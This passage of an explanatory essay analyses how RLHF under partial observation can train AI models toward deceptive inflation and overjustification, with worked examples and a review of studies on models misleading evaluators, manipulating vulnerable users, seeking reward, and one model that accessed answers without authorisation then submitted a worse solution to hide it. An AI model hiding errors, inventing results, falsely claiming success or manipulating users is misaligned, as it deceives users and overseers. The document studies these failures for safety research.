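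Small evaluation errors can cause only small regret. If the evaluator is never wrong by more than 0.2 about any trajectory, two policies' evaluation errors can differ by at most 0.4, so the regret can't exceed 0.4. In Example A with even odds, the second-best policy is worth 0.5 less than the best, so such an evaluator would always get the best policy, normal logging.

### Separating one pair of trajectories

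In Example A, the user can't interpret a log that shows nothing after the driver installation, or one that is completely empty. For training to find the true optimum, the user only needs to know what happened after the driver installation in the first case.

Suppose the log marks every suppressed failure that occurs with the drivers in place. (The model then needs separate states for suppressed failures with and without drivers, because otherwise the mark would also appear in the empty logs.) The user now correctly judges all three choices available once the drivers are in place. With r = 1, the apparent values are as follows.

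| After installing the drivers | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | −3.4 |

The user still can't interpret a completely empty log, but this no longer matters because the user never values such a log above 0, and the best choice after the drivers is always worth at least 1. Training therefore selects the true optimum however suspicious the user is.

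Separating the empty logs instead doesn't have this effect. At p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the assistant still learns to hide errors. At p = 0.1 and p_H = 0.9, it learns to do nothing. This is because the user now correctly values doing nothing at 0, while a visible failed attempt still lowers the user's value for normal logging to −2.5 and suspicion lowers the value for stopping to −4.4. An extra observation helps if it removes a confusion that affects the choice between the best policy and its competitors.

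### An evaluator who knows the policy

An evaluator can also avoid the failure by knowing more, even if its observations don't improve. As noted earlier, J_obs equals J for a Bayesian evaluator who knows the environment and the exact policy. This result is Lang and colleagues' Proposition D.1, and it holds however poor the observations are. To prove it, let P(t) be the probability that the policy produces trajectory t, P(o | t) the probability that t produces the observations o, and P(o) the overall probability of o under the policy.

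1. After seeing o, the evaluator expects a return equal to the sum over t of B(t | o) × G(t). Averaging over everything they might see gives J_obs = the sum over o and t of P(o) × B(t | o) × G(t).
2. The evaluator's belief is the correct posterior for this policy, so Bayes' rule gives P(o) × B(t | o) = P(t) × P(o | t).
3. Substituting this and summing over o removes P(o | t), because the probabilities of everything that t could look like add up to 1. What remains is the sum over t of P(t) × G(t), which is J.

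The evaluator can still be wrong about individual trajectories. A user who knows that the fast backup method works 40% of the time values each of its backups at 4, which overrates the corrupt ones by 4 and underrates the usable ones by 6. Averaged over all the fast backups, the overrating and the underrating are each 2.4, so they cancel. The proof also covers random observations and an evaluator who sees nothing. Lang and colleagues remark that someone with this much knowledge could calculate the policy's expected return without watching it.

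The difficulty is that the correct belief depends on the policy, which training keeps changing. In Example A with a 10% chance of success and r = 1, the user might learn exactly what the current assistant does after each round of training, then use that belief to judge all the alternatives.

| The user knows that the assistant | p_H | Stop | Normal logging | Hide errors | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
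| stops after the drivers | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 2 | Hide errors |
| hides errors | 1 | −5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | Normal logging |

The assistant starts with the best policy, but the first round of training replaces it. After the second round, nothing contradicts the user's suspicion, so training stays at a policy worth −2.5, even though the user was right about the current assistant in every round.

The proposition would help only if the user judged each candidate policy by the belief that is correct for that policy. The values would then be 1, −2.5 and −3.4, so stopping would have the highest value. But a learner that gives each trajectory a single return can't represent these judgements. The trajectory in which the assistant stops after the drivers would be worth 1 if it came from an assistant that always stops. If it came from one that stops half the time and hides errors otherwise, the user would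 put the chance of a hidden failure at about 47%, and the same trajectory would seem worth about −1.8.

### Hiding bad luck

Knowing the environment but not the policy may not help the evaluator at all. In the earlier example about luck, the two starts are worth −10 and 2. After a bad start, the best policy takes a detour that adds 2, which reveals that the start was bad.

Let q be the probability the evaluator assigns to a good start when the assistant goes straight to the end. After a bad start, going straight to the end looks worth −10 + 12q to the evaluator, while the detour looks worth −8. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide a bad start whenever q is above 1/6. In Lang and colleagues' general version, the assistant hides a bad start if the reward for the detour is smaller than q times the difference in value between the two starts.

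Their evaluator in this example is a Bayesian who knows how often each start occurs and has some expectation, λ, of how likely the assistant is to go straight to the end after a bad start. This gives

q = P(good start) / [P(good start) + λ × P(bad start)].

If the two starts are equally common, q is 1/(1 + λ), which is at least one half whatever the evaluator expects of the assistant. Because q is always well above 1/6, this evaluator always gets an assistant that hides bad luck.

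The evaluator's expectations do matter if good starts are rare. When only one start in ten is good, q falls below 1/6 once λ exceeds 5/9. An evaluator who thinks the assistant hides bad luck at least 60% of the time will therefore train an assistant that never hides it. If the evaluator then learns this, λ drops to 0 and q rises to 1. Another round of training with this belief would make the assistant hide its bad luck again.

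The same threshold applies when an assistant gives up value to reveal a good start. Suppose the starts are worth 10 and −2, and taking the detour after a good start reduces the value by 2. To the evaluator, the detour looks worth 8 and going straight to the end looks worth 10 − 12q, where q is now the probability that the evaluator gives to the bad start. The assistant takes the detour whenever q is above 1/6, which is always the case when the two starts are equally common.

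### When no way of choosing works

The backup example showed that a different way of choosing between logs may not help. Lang and colleagues prove this in Example D.4, assuming only that the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. The example has three outcomes, two equally bad and one better. The better outcome looks the same as one of the bad ones, and trying to reach it sometimes leads to the other bad one.

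For example, suppose a user asks for a report on last month's sales. The assistant can deliver nothing, invent the figures or look them up. A real report is worth 10 to the user, and an invented report or no report is worth 0. The database is unavailable 10% of the time, and looking up the figures then produces no report. The user can't tell real figures from invented ones.

| Policy | True value | What the user sees |
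|---|---|---|
| Deliver nothing | 0 | No report |
| Invent the figures | 0 | A report every time |
| Look up the figures | 9 | A report 90% of the time, otherwise none |

As with the backups, training selects a policy that invents the figures if a report scores higher than no report, and one that delivers nothing if a report scores lower. Lang and colleagues consider only these two cases, but the user could also be indifferent between a report and no report. All three policies would then score equally, so training would not favor looking up the figures.

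Looking up the figures produces the same mix of observations as inventing them 90% of the time and delivering nothing the rest of the time. Its score is therefore a weighted average of the scores for always inventing the figures and always delivering nothing, so at least one of those policies scores as high or higher. If a mixture of other policies can reproduce a policy's observations, that policy can never be the only best one, whatever the evaluator prefers.

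The installation tasks are less severe because a user could get a better policy by choosing against their own estimates of the outcomes, which wouldn't help in the report example. At p = 0.1 in Example A, a user who scored a silent log above a successful CUDA installation would get the best policy, which is to stop after installing the drivers. In Example B, a user could get quiet installations by scoring a visible failure above silence, and silence above a verbose success. Both users would need to know the task well enough to see why they should score this way.

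### How common the failure is

Lang and colleagues prove what must happen when naive RLHF selects an inferior policy, but they don't estimate how often it does. Research on reward hacking partly answers that question. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a separate paper from the one on identifiability, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study training on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward. They call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. A pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the two functions rank some two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders.

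This is the hypothesis of Lemma D.2 with J_obs as the proxy, so the worse of those two policies must exhibit deception, overjustification, or both relative to the better one.

Unhackable pairs are very rare. Skalse and colleagues show that proxies that leave out part of the true reward, or overlook fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes, are usually hackable. According to their abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. Two reward functions that rank all the policies in the same way are also unhackable, an exception that the abstract omits but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes when it restates the theorem.

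A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. If two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither treats all policies as equal, some small shift in these frequencies raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. The theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to it, so such a shift is among the available changes.

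Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't immediately cover partial observation, because it concerns reward functions and the apparent return may not be a sum of rewards, as in the example of the silent backup followed by a disk warning. The argument can be extended, although the theorem itself doesn't include this step. If we treat the whole history of an episode as its current state and give the entire return as a reward at the end, any return function becomes a reward function. If the assistant's actions can depend on that history in any way, J and J_obs then form a hackable pair unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

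However, Lang and colleagues' policies respond only to the current state. The set of such policies may not contain an open subset of the history-dependent policies, so the extended result doesn't cover every environment in their model. It does cover the installation tasks, because there is only one way for the assistant to reach each state where it has a meaningful choice.

Training can succeed even when a hackable pair exists. In Example A with p = 0.5, p_H = 0.9 and r = 1, naive RLHF correctly selects normal logging. Doing nothing is worth 0 but looks worth −5.4 to the evaluator, while trying CUDA without the drivers is worth −5 and looks worth −5. The evaluator therefore ranks these two policies in reverse, but the reversal is harmless because training selects neither. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the requirement that no reversal occur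 between any two policies particularly strict. In one proof, it checks for a reversal only between the policy that its learned reward favours and a reference policy.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists as long as the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on a single line. This is the corrected form of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem given in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an evaluator's apparent return will be such a proxy. Even if it is, training could settle on the worse of two policies, because the definition of unhackability rules out only strict reversals and the proxy may rate the two as equal.

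For Theorem 4.5, a reversal matters only if it affects the top of the ranking. Whether it does depends on how the evaluator's errors compare with the gaps between policies. In Example A with r = 1, training finds the true optimum only if p is above 1/3 and p_H is above 5/6. These settings make up one ninth of the possible combinations of p and p_H. Lang and colleagues built the task to exhibit the failure, so we can't use the fraction to estimate how often it occurs in other tasks.

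The available actions also matter. If the assistant in Example A couldn't suppress errors, the user with p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5 would get normal logging, which is best. Adding the ability to suppress errors changes neither the best policy nor the evaluator, but training now selects hiding. An additional policy can therefore make the result of training worse even when it is never truly better than the existing policies. An evaluator good enough for a system with few options may not be good enough for one with more.

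### When a well-aligned assistant should hide something

So far, the evaluator has only judged, so what they see has mattered only for the training. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), another paper by Emmons and colleagues, uses a model in which the person also acts. A *partially observable assistance game* has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who each see only part of the situation. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and parameters that describe what the human wants. Unlike in Lang and colleagues' model, the assistant's actions can directly affect what the human observes.

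In such a game, an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person may still have reason to restrict what the person sees. Suppose a traveller picks a quiet or a central hotel for tonight, and the assistant then books the same kind for ten more nights. The traveller prefers one kind, but the assistant doesn't know which. A night in the preferred kind is worth 2 more than a night in the other. Tonight one of the two hotels, chosen at random, offers a discount worth 3.

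A traveller who sees the discount and thinks only about tonight takes the discounted hotel. That stay is worth 4 on average, but the assistant learns nothing about their taste from that choice. It then guesses for the remaining nights, which adds 10 on average, for a total of 14. If the assistant hides the discount, the traveller chooses by taste. Tonight is then worth only 3.5, but the assistant learns what to book, and the total rises to 23.5. Hiding the discount is worthwhile only because the traveller can't state their preference. If they could, they would take the discount and still get the right bookings, for a total of 24.

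The choice formula behind RLHF can create a different reason to withhold information. Suppose a person picks between a product worth 1 and another that is equally likely to be worth 0 or −10, and their choices follow the sigmoid with β = 1. The first product is always better, so someone who always made the best choice would gain nothing from more information. If the assistant shows this person a review that reveals the other product's worth, they will choose that product 27% of the time when it is worth 0, because the difference looks small. Averaged over both cases, their loss is about 0.13. Without the review, the other product looks worth −5, and they choose it only about 0.25% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.015.

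In both cases, the assistant withholds something true and the person is better off by their own standards. So evidence that a system restricts what people see doesn't by itself show that it has learned to optimize for how things look to them. Measuring deceptive inflation against a truly optimal policy allows for this, because overestimation that the optimal policy itself causes doesn't count.

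## How far the result applies to trained language models

Theorem 4.5 compares the policy that looks best to the evaluator with one that is actually best, and developers of language models have neither. Their evaluators are ordinary people or imperfect automatic graders, their data are limited, they stop training early, and the models describe their own work.

### Real evaluators

People don't choose by the sigmoid formula, but Lang and colleagues defend it as an optimistic assumption. Emmons agreed with Filan's explanation that the formula gives the learner exact information about preferences, and training still goes wrong. Filan added that evaluators could supply the same information by judging gambles, which doesn't require a precise model of their mistakes. For example, someone who is indifferent between a partial backup and an even chance of a usable or a corrupt one values the partial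 backup halfway between the other two.

This answers the objection that the failures come from an odd model of human error, but it doesn't show that people who choose differently must get results at least as bad. In Example A, with even odds of success, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, suppose silent logs irritate the user so much that they mark each one down by another 3 points, whatever they think happened. Hiding errors then scores 3 instead of 4.5, while normal logging still scores 3.5, so training selects normal logging, the best policy. The claim that results would be at least as bad therefore depends on a prediction about which biases people have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gives that prediction some support, citing research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

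The result requires that the same observations always get the same score. The assumption that evaluators hold beliefs about whole trajectories matters less, as explained earlier. Lang and colleagues assume one evaluator with fixed values, and suggest that this fits cases where a written constitution or model specification guides people's choices. In Wen and colleagues' study, however, different people's verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of only 0.63. When evaluators disagree and the learner doesn't know who is judging, training may no longer maximise average apparent return, for the same reason as with the unreliable log.

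Evaluators of language models also often have all the evidence in front of them but too little time or skill to use it. Emmons said he and his co-authors had this situation in mind. He compared it to playing chess against a computer that can search ten times as many positions, where the value of a position only the computer has reached is like a fact only the computer can see. The paper doesn't work out this analogy.

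### Limited data and limited training

With finite data, the learned return function can be wrong about outputs that nobody compared. Suppose it scores one style of answer at 9, although evaluators would correctly value that style at 2. An honest alternative is worth 6, and evaluators would value it at 6. Training selects the first style and loses 4 in true value. Apparent value falls by the same amount because the evaluators aren't fooled, so neither of the theorem's failures, deception and overjustification, occurs.

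The reply about optimism doesn't help here. Practice may well be worse than the model, but it can be worse in a way the theorem doesn't describe. Wen and colleagues consider this kind of failure less harmful than misleading people, since anyone who recognises a bad output can reject it. Their example is a summarisation model that scored well on an automatic measure but produced barely readable summaries.

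Training that stops early, or penalises distance from the starting model, also need not reach the true optimum. Suppose the best answer is worth 10 and the usual one 5, evaluators judge both correctly, and the starting model gives the best answer 1% of the time. With a penalty weight τ of 5, the formula behind direct preference optimization gives a new share of only about 2.7%, so nearly all the possible gain is lost despite correct evaluation. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had analysed only the optimal policy under RLHF, and hadn't studied how training reaches it or what happens when it falls short.

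The penalty does guarantee something about the starting model, however. Let K(π) be the distance penalty, which is zero for the starting model π₀ and positive for any other policy. If the trained policy π has the highest possible value of J_obs − τK, it must score at least as well as π₀:

J_obs(π) − τK(π) ≥ J_obs(π₀), and so J_obs(π) ≥ J_obs(π₀) + τK(π).

Any change from such training therefore raises apparent value. In the earlier backup example with three responses, overestimation also rose, from 2.33 to 3.28, so the trained model shows deceptive inflation relative to the starting model.

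### Models that report on their own work

Much of what people see of a language model's work is text the model wrote. Lang and colleagues exclude this text by letting observations depend only on the state. Their setup can easily include it if everything written so far counts as part of the state and the evaluator observes that part.

The repair adds many new policies, because the assistant can now claim success whatever it did. Suppose a task succeeds 70% of the time when the assistant tries, and success is worth 10. The evaluator believes a claim of success with probability 0.8 and always believes an admission of failure.

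| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Overestimation E⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and report honestly | 7 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Try, and always claim success | 7 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Don't try, and claim success | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Training rewards both dishonest policies more than the honest one, and rewards trying and not trying equally. Here the reply about optimism is a better answer, since leaving out reports removes an easy way to mislead. But leaving them out isn't always an optimistic assumption, because if the evaluator can check some claims, honest reports may supply information that nothing else would. Lang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, which describes cases where the model knowingly gave incorrect information or omitted something important.

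### Comparing two checkpoints

Lemma D.2 avoids most of these difficulties because it holds for any two policies. Applying it doesn't require finding the optimal policy, assuming a choice formula or supposing that training has finished. The two policies can be *checkpoints*, which are versions of the model saved during training. If the later checkpoint looks better to evaluators but is actually worse, it must exhibit deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the earlier one.

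Suppose 60 of 100 answers from a model are correct and evaluators approve 62. After more training, 55 of 100 are correct and evaluators approve 70. If each correct answer adds 1 to true value and each approved answer adds 1 to apparent value, true value has fallen by 5 and apparent value has risen by 8. The rise in overestimation and the fall in underestimation must therefore add up to 13. For example, the number of wrong answers that evaluators approve might rise from 14 to 24 while the number of correct answers that they reject falls from 12 to 9, in which case the later checkpoint would show both deception and overjustification.

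In this more general form, the lemma no longer predicts anything about training, so someone has to measure whether true value fell. The same evaluators should also judge both checkpoints without knowing which is which, because otherwise a change in their standards could look like a change in the model.

The evaluators must also give absolute estimates, because comparisons can show that the later checkpoint looks better but not which failure occurred. Suppose the earlier checkpoint is worth 10, the later one 8, and comparisons show that the later one looks better by 1. If evaluators value the two at 12 and 13, overestimation rises from 2 to 5, which is deceptive inflation. If they value them at 5 and 6, underestimation falls from 5 to 2, which is overjustification. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so a leaderboard built only from people's choices between pairs of answers can't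 separate the two failures, even if someone also measures true value.

### An early test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues measured almost everything this reading of the lemma requires, using two tasks in which correctness is known. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

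The models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers tried two learned reward functions, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, the training reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program.

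The programming reward is a clear case of a partly informed grader, because it cannot distinguish a correct program from one that passes only the two simplest tests. Every correct program passes those tests, so this grader never underestimates a program. Any failure that the theorem guarantees relative to this grader must therefore be deceptive inflation alone.

The main results come from human evaluations, which were separate from the automatic grading. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The changes in approval below are in percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

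| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues don't report the theorem's two errors, but their figures imply them. When both judgements and outcomes are 0 or 1, overestimation error is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. The two errors add up to the evaluators' error rate, and overestimation error minus underestimation error equals the approval rate minus the correctness rate. Assuming correctness stayed the same, the errors changed by the following percentage points.

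| Training reward | Change in overestimation E⁺ | Change in underestimation E⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Questions, general | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Programs, two tests | +14.4 | +0.1 |

Each one-point rise in correctness would lower the first change by half a point and raise the second by half a point. Both parts of the definition therefore hold, so all three trained models exhibit deceptive inflation relative to their starting models. The lemma doesn't guarantee this result, because correctness didn't fall.

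The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't simply trying less hard. Their comments and the outputs suggest that the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also suggest that the trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students evaluating it relied on their own simple tests, which its incorrect programs often passed. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

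The theorem requires a comparison with a truly optimal policy, which Wen and colleagues didn't have. Their nearest substitute was a model trained on correctness itself. Its correctness improved, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused much of the effect.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues present their training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributing much of the effect to serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit.

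Researchers who re-examined the question-answering runs found that the reward functions scored arguments without access to the passage. The model being trained usually saw only the passage's opening, which they estimated was too little to settle the question in about 88% of cases. When they gave the full passage to both the reward function and the model, used a newer model and asked it to reason before answering, its accuracy rose above 70% and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. The original team replied that cutting long inputs is common, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward function to imitate people with no time to check it.

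A reward function that never sees the missing passage is a partly informed grader of the kind the theorem concerns. But the theorem also assumes that the policy sees the full state, and a model that can't see the passage mostly can't learn to answer correctly. The lack of improvement in correctness therefore doesn't show that training gave up correct answers for persuasive ones.

The human judgements still show that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but they no longer support an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting with the general reward function, without human evaluators, and changed several things at once. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompt, accuracy fell back to near chance, yet correctness still didn't decline as reward rose. So the missing text can't fully explain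 the original pattern. Their objections apply less to the programming result. Some task descriptions were cut there too, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

### Training on users' approval

Carroll, one of these critics, had already found deception in a different kind of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, in settings that resemble everyday use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others.

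A single evaluator with a fixed belief can still represent this case if the state includes the user's identity, which the policy can infer from the conversation. But the theorem's averages then hide much of the problem. If a model misleads 2% of users into overestimating its help by 5 points and is honest with the rest, the average overestimation across users is only 0.1 points. An audit of 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 13% chance of including none of the misled ones.

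Williams and Carroll's main findings describe the models' behaviour, but don't measure the theorem's two errors or the true return by the users' own standards. This matters for manipulation because the theorem keeps the evaluator's values fixed, while a manipulated user may approve after coming to want something different, without any false belief about what they received. The users were also simulated, so the study shows what behaviour training can produce when some users are vulnerable, but not how many real users are.

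### Behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tests models for *reward-seeking*, defined as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Deceptive inflation doesn't require a model to act on beliefs about its grader.

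Researchers trained two copies of a model further on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The starting models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

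| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the rates themselves. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because both drew attention to honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations on matters such as code style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though by different amounts in different evaluations. In a separate model deliberately trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

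None of this measures apparent value, true value or either error. The documents changed the grader's supposed preferences, not what it could observe, and no evaluator formed a mistaken estimate. The study does add evidence about the internal causes that the theorem leaves out. A model that habitually suppresses errors may keep doing so under a new grader, whereas a reward-seeking model may change its behavior as soon as it learns that the grader has changed. A reward-seeking model's low rate of promise-breaking under an honest grader is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave under a careless one.

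A closer test of the theorem would keep the grader's preferences the same and vary the documents' description of what it can observe. One copy of the model could learn from documents in which the grader reads every command, and another from documents in which it reads only the final summary. If the second copy hid more failures, and people who read only its summaries overestimated its work, the experiment would connect reward-seeking to deceptive inflation.

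Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos that comes close to overjustification. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up accuracy to look better, but this isn't overjustification in the intended sense, because the worse solution concealed the unauthorised access.

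### Long answers as possible overjustification

Unnecessarily long answers are the most natural place to look for overjustification in language models, since they resemble the unwanted NumPy log, but there is little measured evidence. Wen and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer answers of lower quality. The drop in quality fits the loss of true value in overjustification, but it doesn't show whether evaluators had underestimated the shorter answers.

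Long answers could equally come from deceptive inflation, if length makes wrong answers look more credible, or from a learned reward function that favors length when people don't. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and reading a long answer lowers the user's utility by 1.

| Answer | Correct: worth | Correct: looks worth | Wrong: worth | Wrong: looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
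| Long | 9 | 9 | −1 | 6 |

Switching to long answers lowers true value from 5 to 4 and raises apparent value from 5 to 7.5. The switch is overjustification because underestimation falls from 1.5 to 0. It is also deceptive inflation because overestimation rises from 1.5 to 3.5. If the long wrong answer looked worth only 2, overestimation would stay at 1.5 and overjustification would be the only failure.

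To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a quick judgement of each answer from an ordinary evaluator and an informed judgement, on the same scale, that takes the effort of reading into account. They would need both judgements for an earlier and a later checkpoint, with correct and wrong answers counted separately. They could also cut the supporting material from the later checkpoint's answers and collect new judgements. If evaluators then underestimated correct answers more, but informed users still preferred the shorter versions, the extra text would fit the theory's description of overjustification.

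Wen and colleagues' data come closest to testing the first half of this, but they don't show the pattern. By the calculation above, underestimation fell by about 1 point in one setting and didn't fall in the other two, while correctness stayed about the same. The trained programming model even made its work harder to understand. But a score based only on correctness doesn't include the time an evaluator loses on an unwanted explanation, so it would miss the kind of overjustification in the NumPy example.

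Emmons suggested to Filan that training might avoid overjustification if the learner infers what is good about individual states. Such a learner might discover that people value the result but dislike the visible proof of success, and then deliver the result alone, whereas a learner that scores only complete trajectories will always rank one with visible proof highest. Reward functions for language models generalise from one answer to another, but none of these studies tested whether they generalise in this way.

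## What can be recovered when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Naive RLHF treats the evaluator's judgement of a log as a judgement of everything that happened. Suppose the learner instead knows which log the evaluator saw in each comparison and what the evaluator believed after reading it.

In the backup example, a user who reads "backup finished" gives a probability of 0.7 to a usable backup. Their comparisons with the partial backup, which they correctly value at 5, show that "backup finished" looks worth 7 to them. The learner therefore knows that

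0.7 × (return of a usable backup) + 0.3 × (return of a corrupt backup) = 7.

The true returns, 10 and 0, satisfy this equation, but 7 and 7, which naive RLHF would infer, and 4 and 14 also satisfy it. Even exact knowledge of the user's belief doesn't determine whether the user prefers usable backups to corrupt ones. Lang and colleagues work out when comparisons leave this kind of ambiguity and which returns remain possible.

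### Two matrices

The *belief matrix* B has a row for each log the evaluator might see and a column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that trajectory after seeing that log, so every row adds up to one. Multiplying B by the list of true returns G gives BG, the return the evaluator expects after seeing each log. The evaluator's choices depend on the returns only through BG.

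The second matrix, Γ, turns rewards into returns. It has a row for each trajectory and a column for each state, and each entry is the number of times the trajectory visits the state. With a discount factor below 1, later visits count for less. This is Γ for Example B, the task with Python and NumPy, where installing NumPy without Python always fails.

| Trajectory | Start | Python installed | NumPy, quiet | NumPy, verbose | Failed | End |
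|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NumPy fails without Python | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Python, then stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Python, then quiet success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Python, then verbose success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Python, then NumPy fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The *kernel* of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave every log's expected return unchanged. In the backup example, one such change adds 3 to the return of a usable backup and subtracts 7 from the return of a corrupt one. The expected return changes by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so the evaluator's choices can't reveal the change.

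The *image* of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. It usually excludes many return functions. In Example B, it includes only those for which the gap in return between stopping and a visible failure is the same with and without Python.

### What the comparisons determine

Theorem 5.2 says that a return function Ĝ fits all the evaluator's choices if and only if

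Ĝ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the *ambiguity*. If it contains nothing but zero, the comparisons determine the return function up to a constant, as they do when the evaluator sees everything.

The proof inverts the sigmoid once more.

1. If Ĝ and G lead to the same choice probabilities, they give the same difference in expected return between any two logs.
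2. Comparing every log with one fixed log shows that BĜ and BG differ by the same constant c throughout.
3. Each row of B adds up to one, so B leaves a constant unchanged. B therefore turns Ĝ − G − c into zero, which puts this difference in ker B.
4. Rewards produce both Ĝ and G, and an equal reward for every state produces the constant. Rewards can therefore produce Ĝ − G − c too, which puts it in im Γ.

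In the other direction, adding G′ changes no log's expected return, and c cancels in every comparison.

Unlike the theorem about the two failures, this one allows random observations, and the randomness can make the learner's task easier. Suppose option *a* is worth −1 and option *b* is worth 2, and the evaluator sees the correct label two times in three. After seeing either label, they give it a probability of 2/3, so label *a* looks worth 0 and label *b* looks worth 1. A learner who knows the error rate and the evaluator's beliefs has two equations for two unknown returns and recovers the true gap of 3. It doesn't need a record of the labels the evaluator saw, because it can first correct the choice frequencies for the known error rate. A naive learner with β = 1 sees the evaluator pick *a* over *b* 42% of the time and infers a gap of about 0.3.

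If observations are deterministic and some trajectories look alike, there are fewer logs than trajectories, and so too few equations to determine every trajectory's return. Ker B then always contains nonzero vectors, and only the limits on which returns a reward function can produce can remove the ambiguity.

### How Example B gives away the hidden return

In Example B, the user is uncertain about what happened only when the log shows nothing after Python is installed. If they then assign probability p_D = 0.9 to a quiet success, adding 1 to the return of a quiet success and subtracting 9 from the return of stopping leaves the log's expected return the same. Every change in ker B is a multiple of this one, so none of them changes the returns of the other four trajectories.

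No rewards can produce such a change. The first two trajectories in the table must keep their returns, so the rewards of the failed state and the end state must change by the same amount. The return for stopping after Python then changes by as much as the return for failing after Python, which is zero, so the ambiguity is also zero.

The learner can calculate the hidden return with the same steps, again leaving out the reward for Python. From the user's choices, the learner can infer that a visible failure without Python is 1 worse than doing nothing, so a step in the failed state is worth 1 less than a step in the end state. The user values a visible failure after Python at −1, so stopping after Python must be worth 0. The user values the silent log at 4.5, and 4.5 = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0, so a quiet success is worth 5. A doubtful user with p_D = 0.1 values the same log at 0.5, which also gives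 5 for a quiet success.

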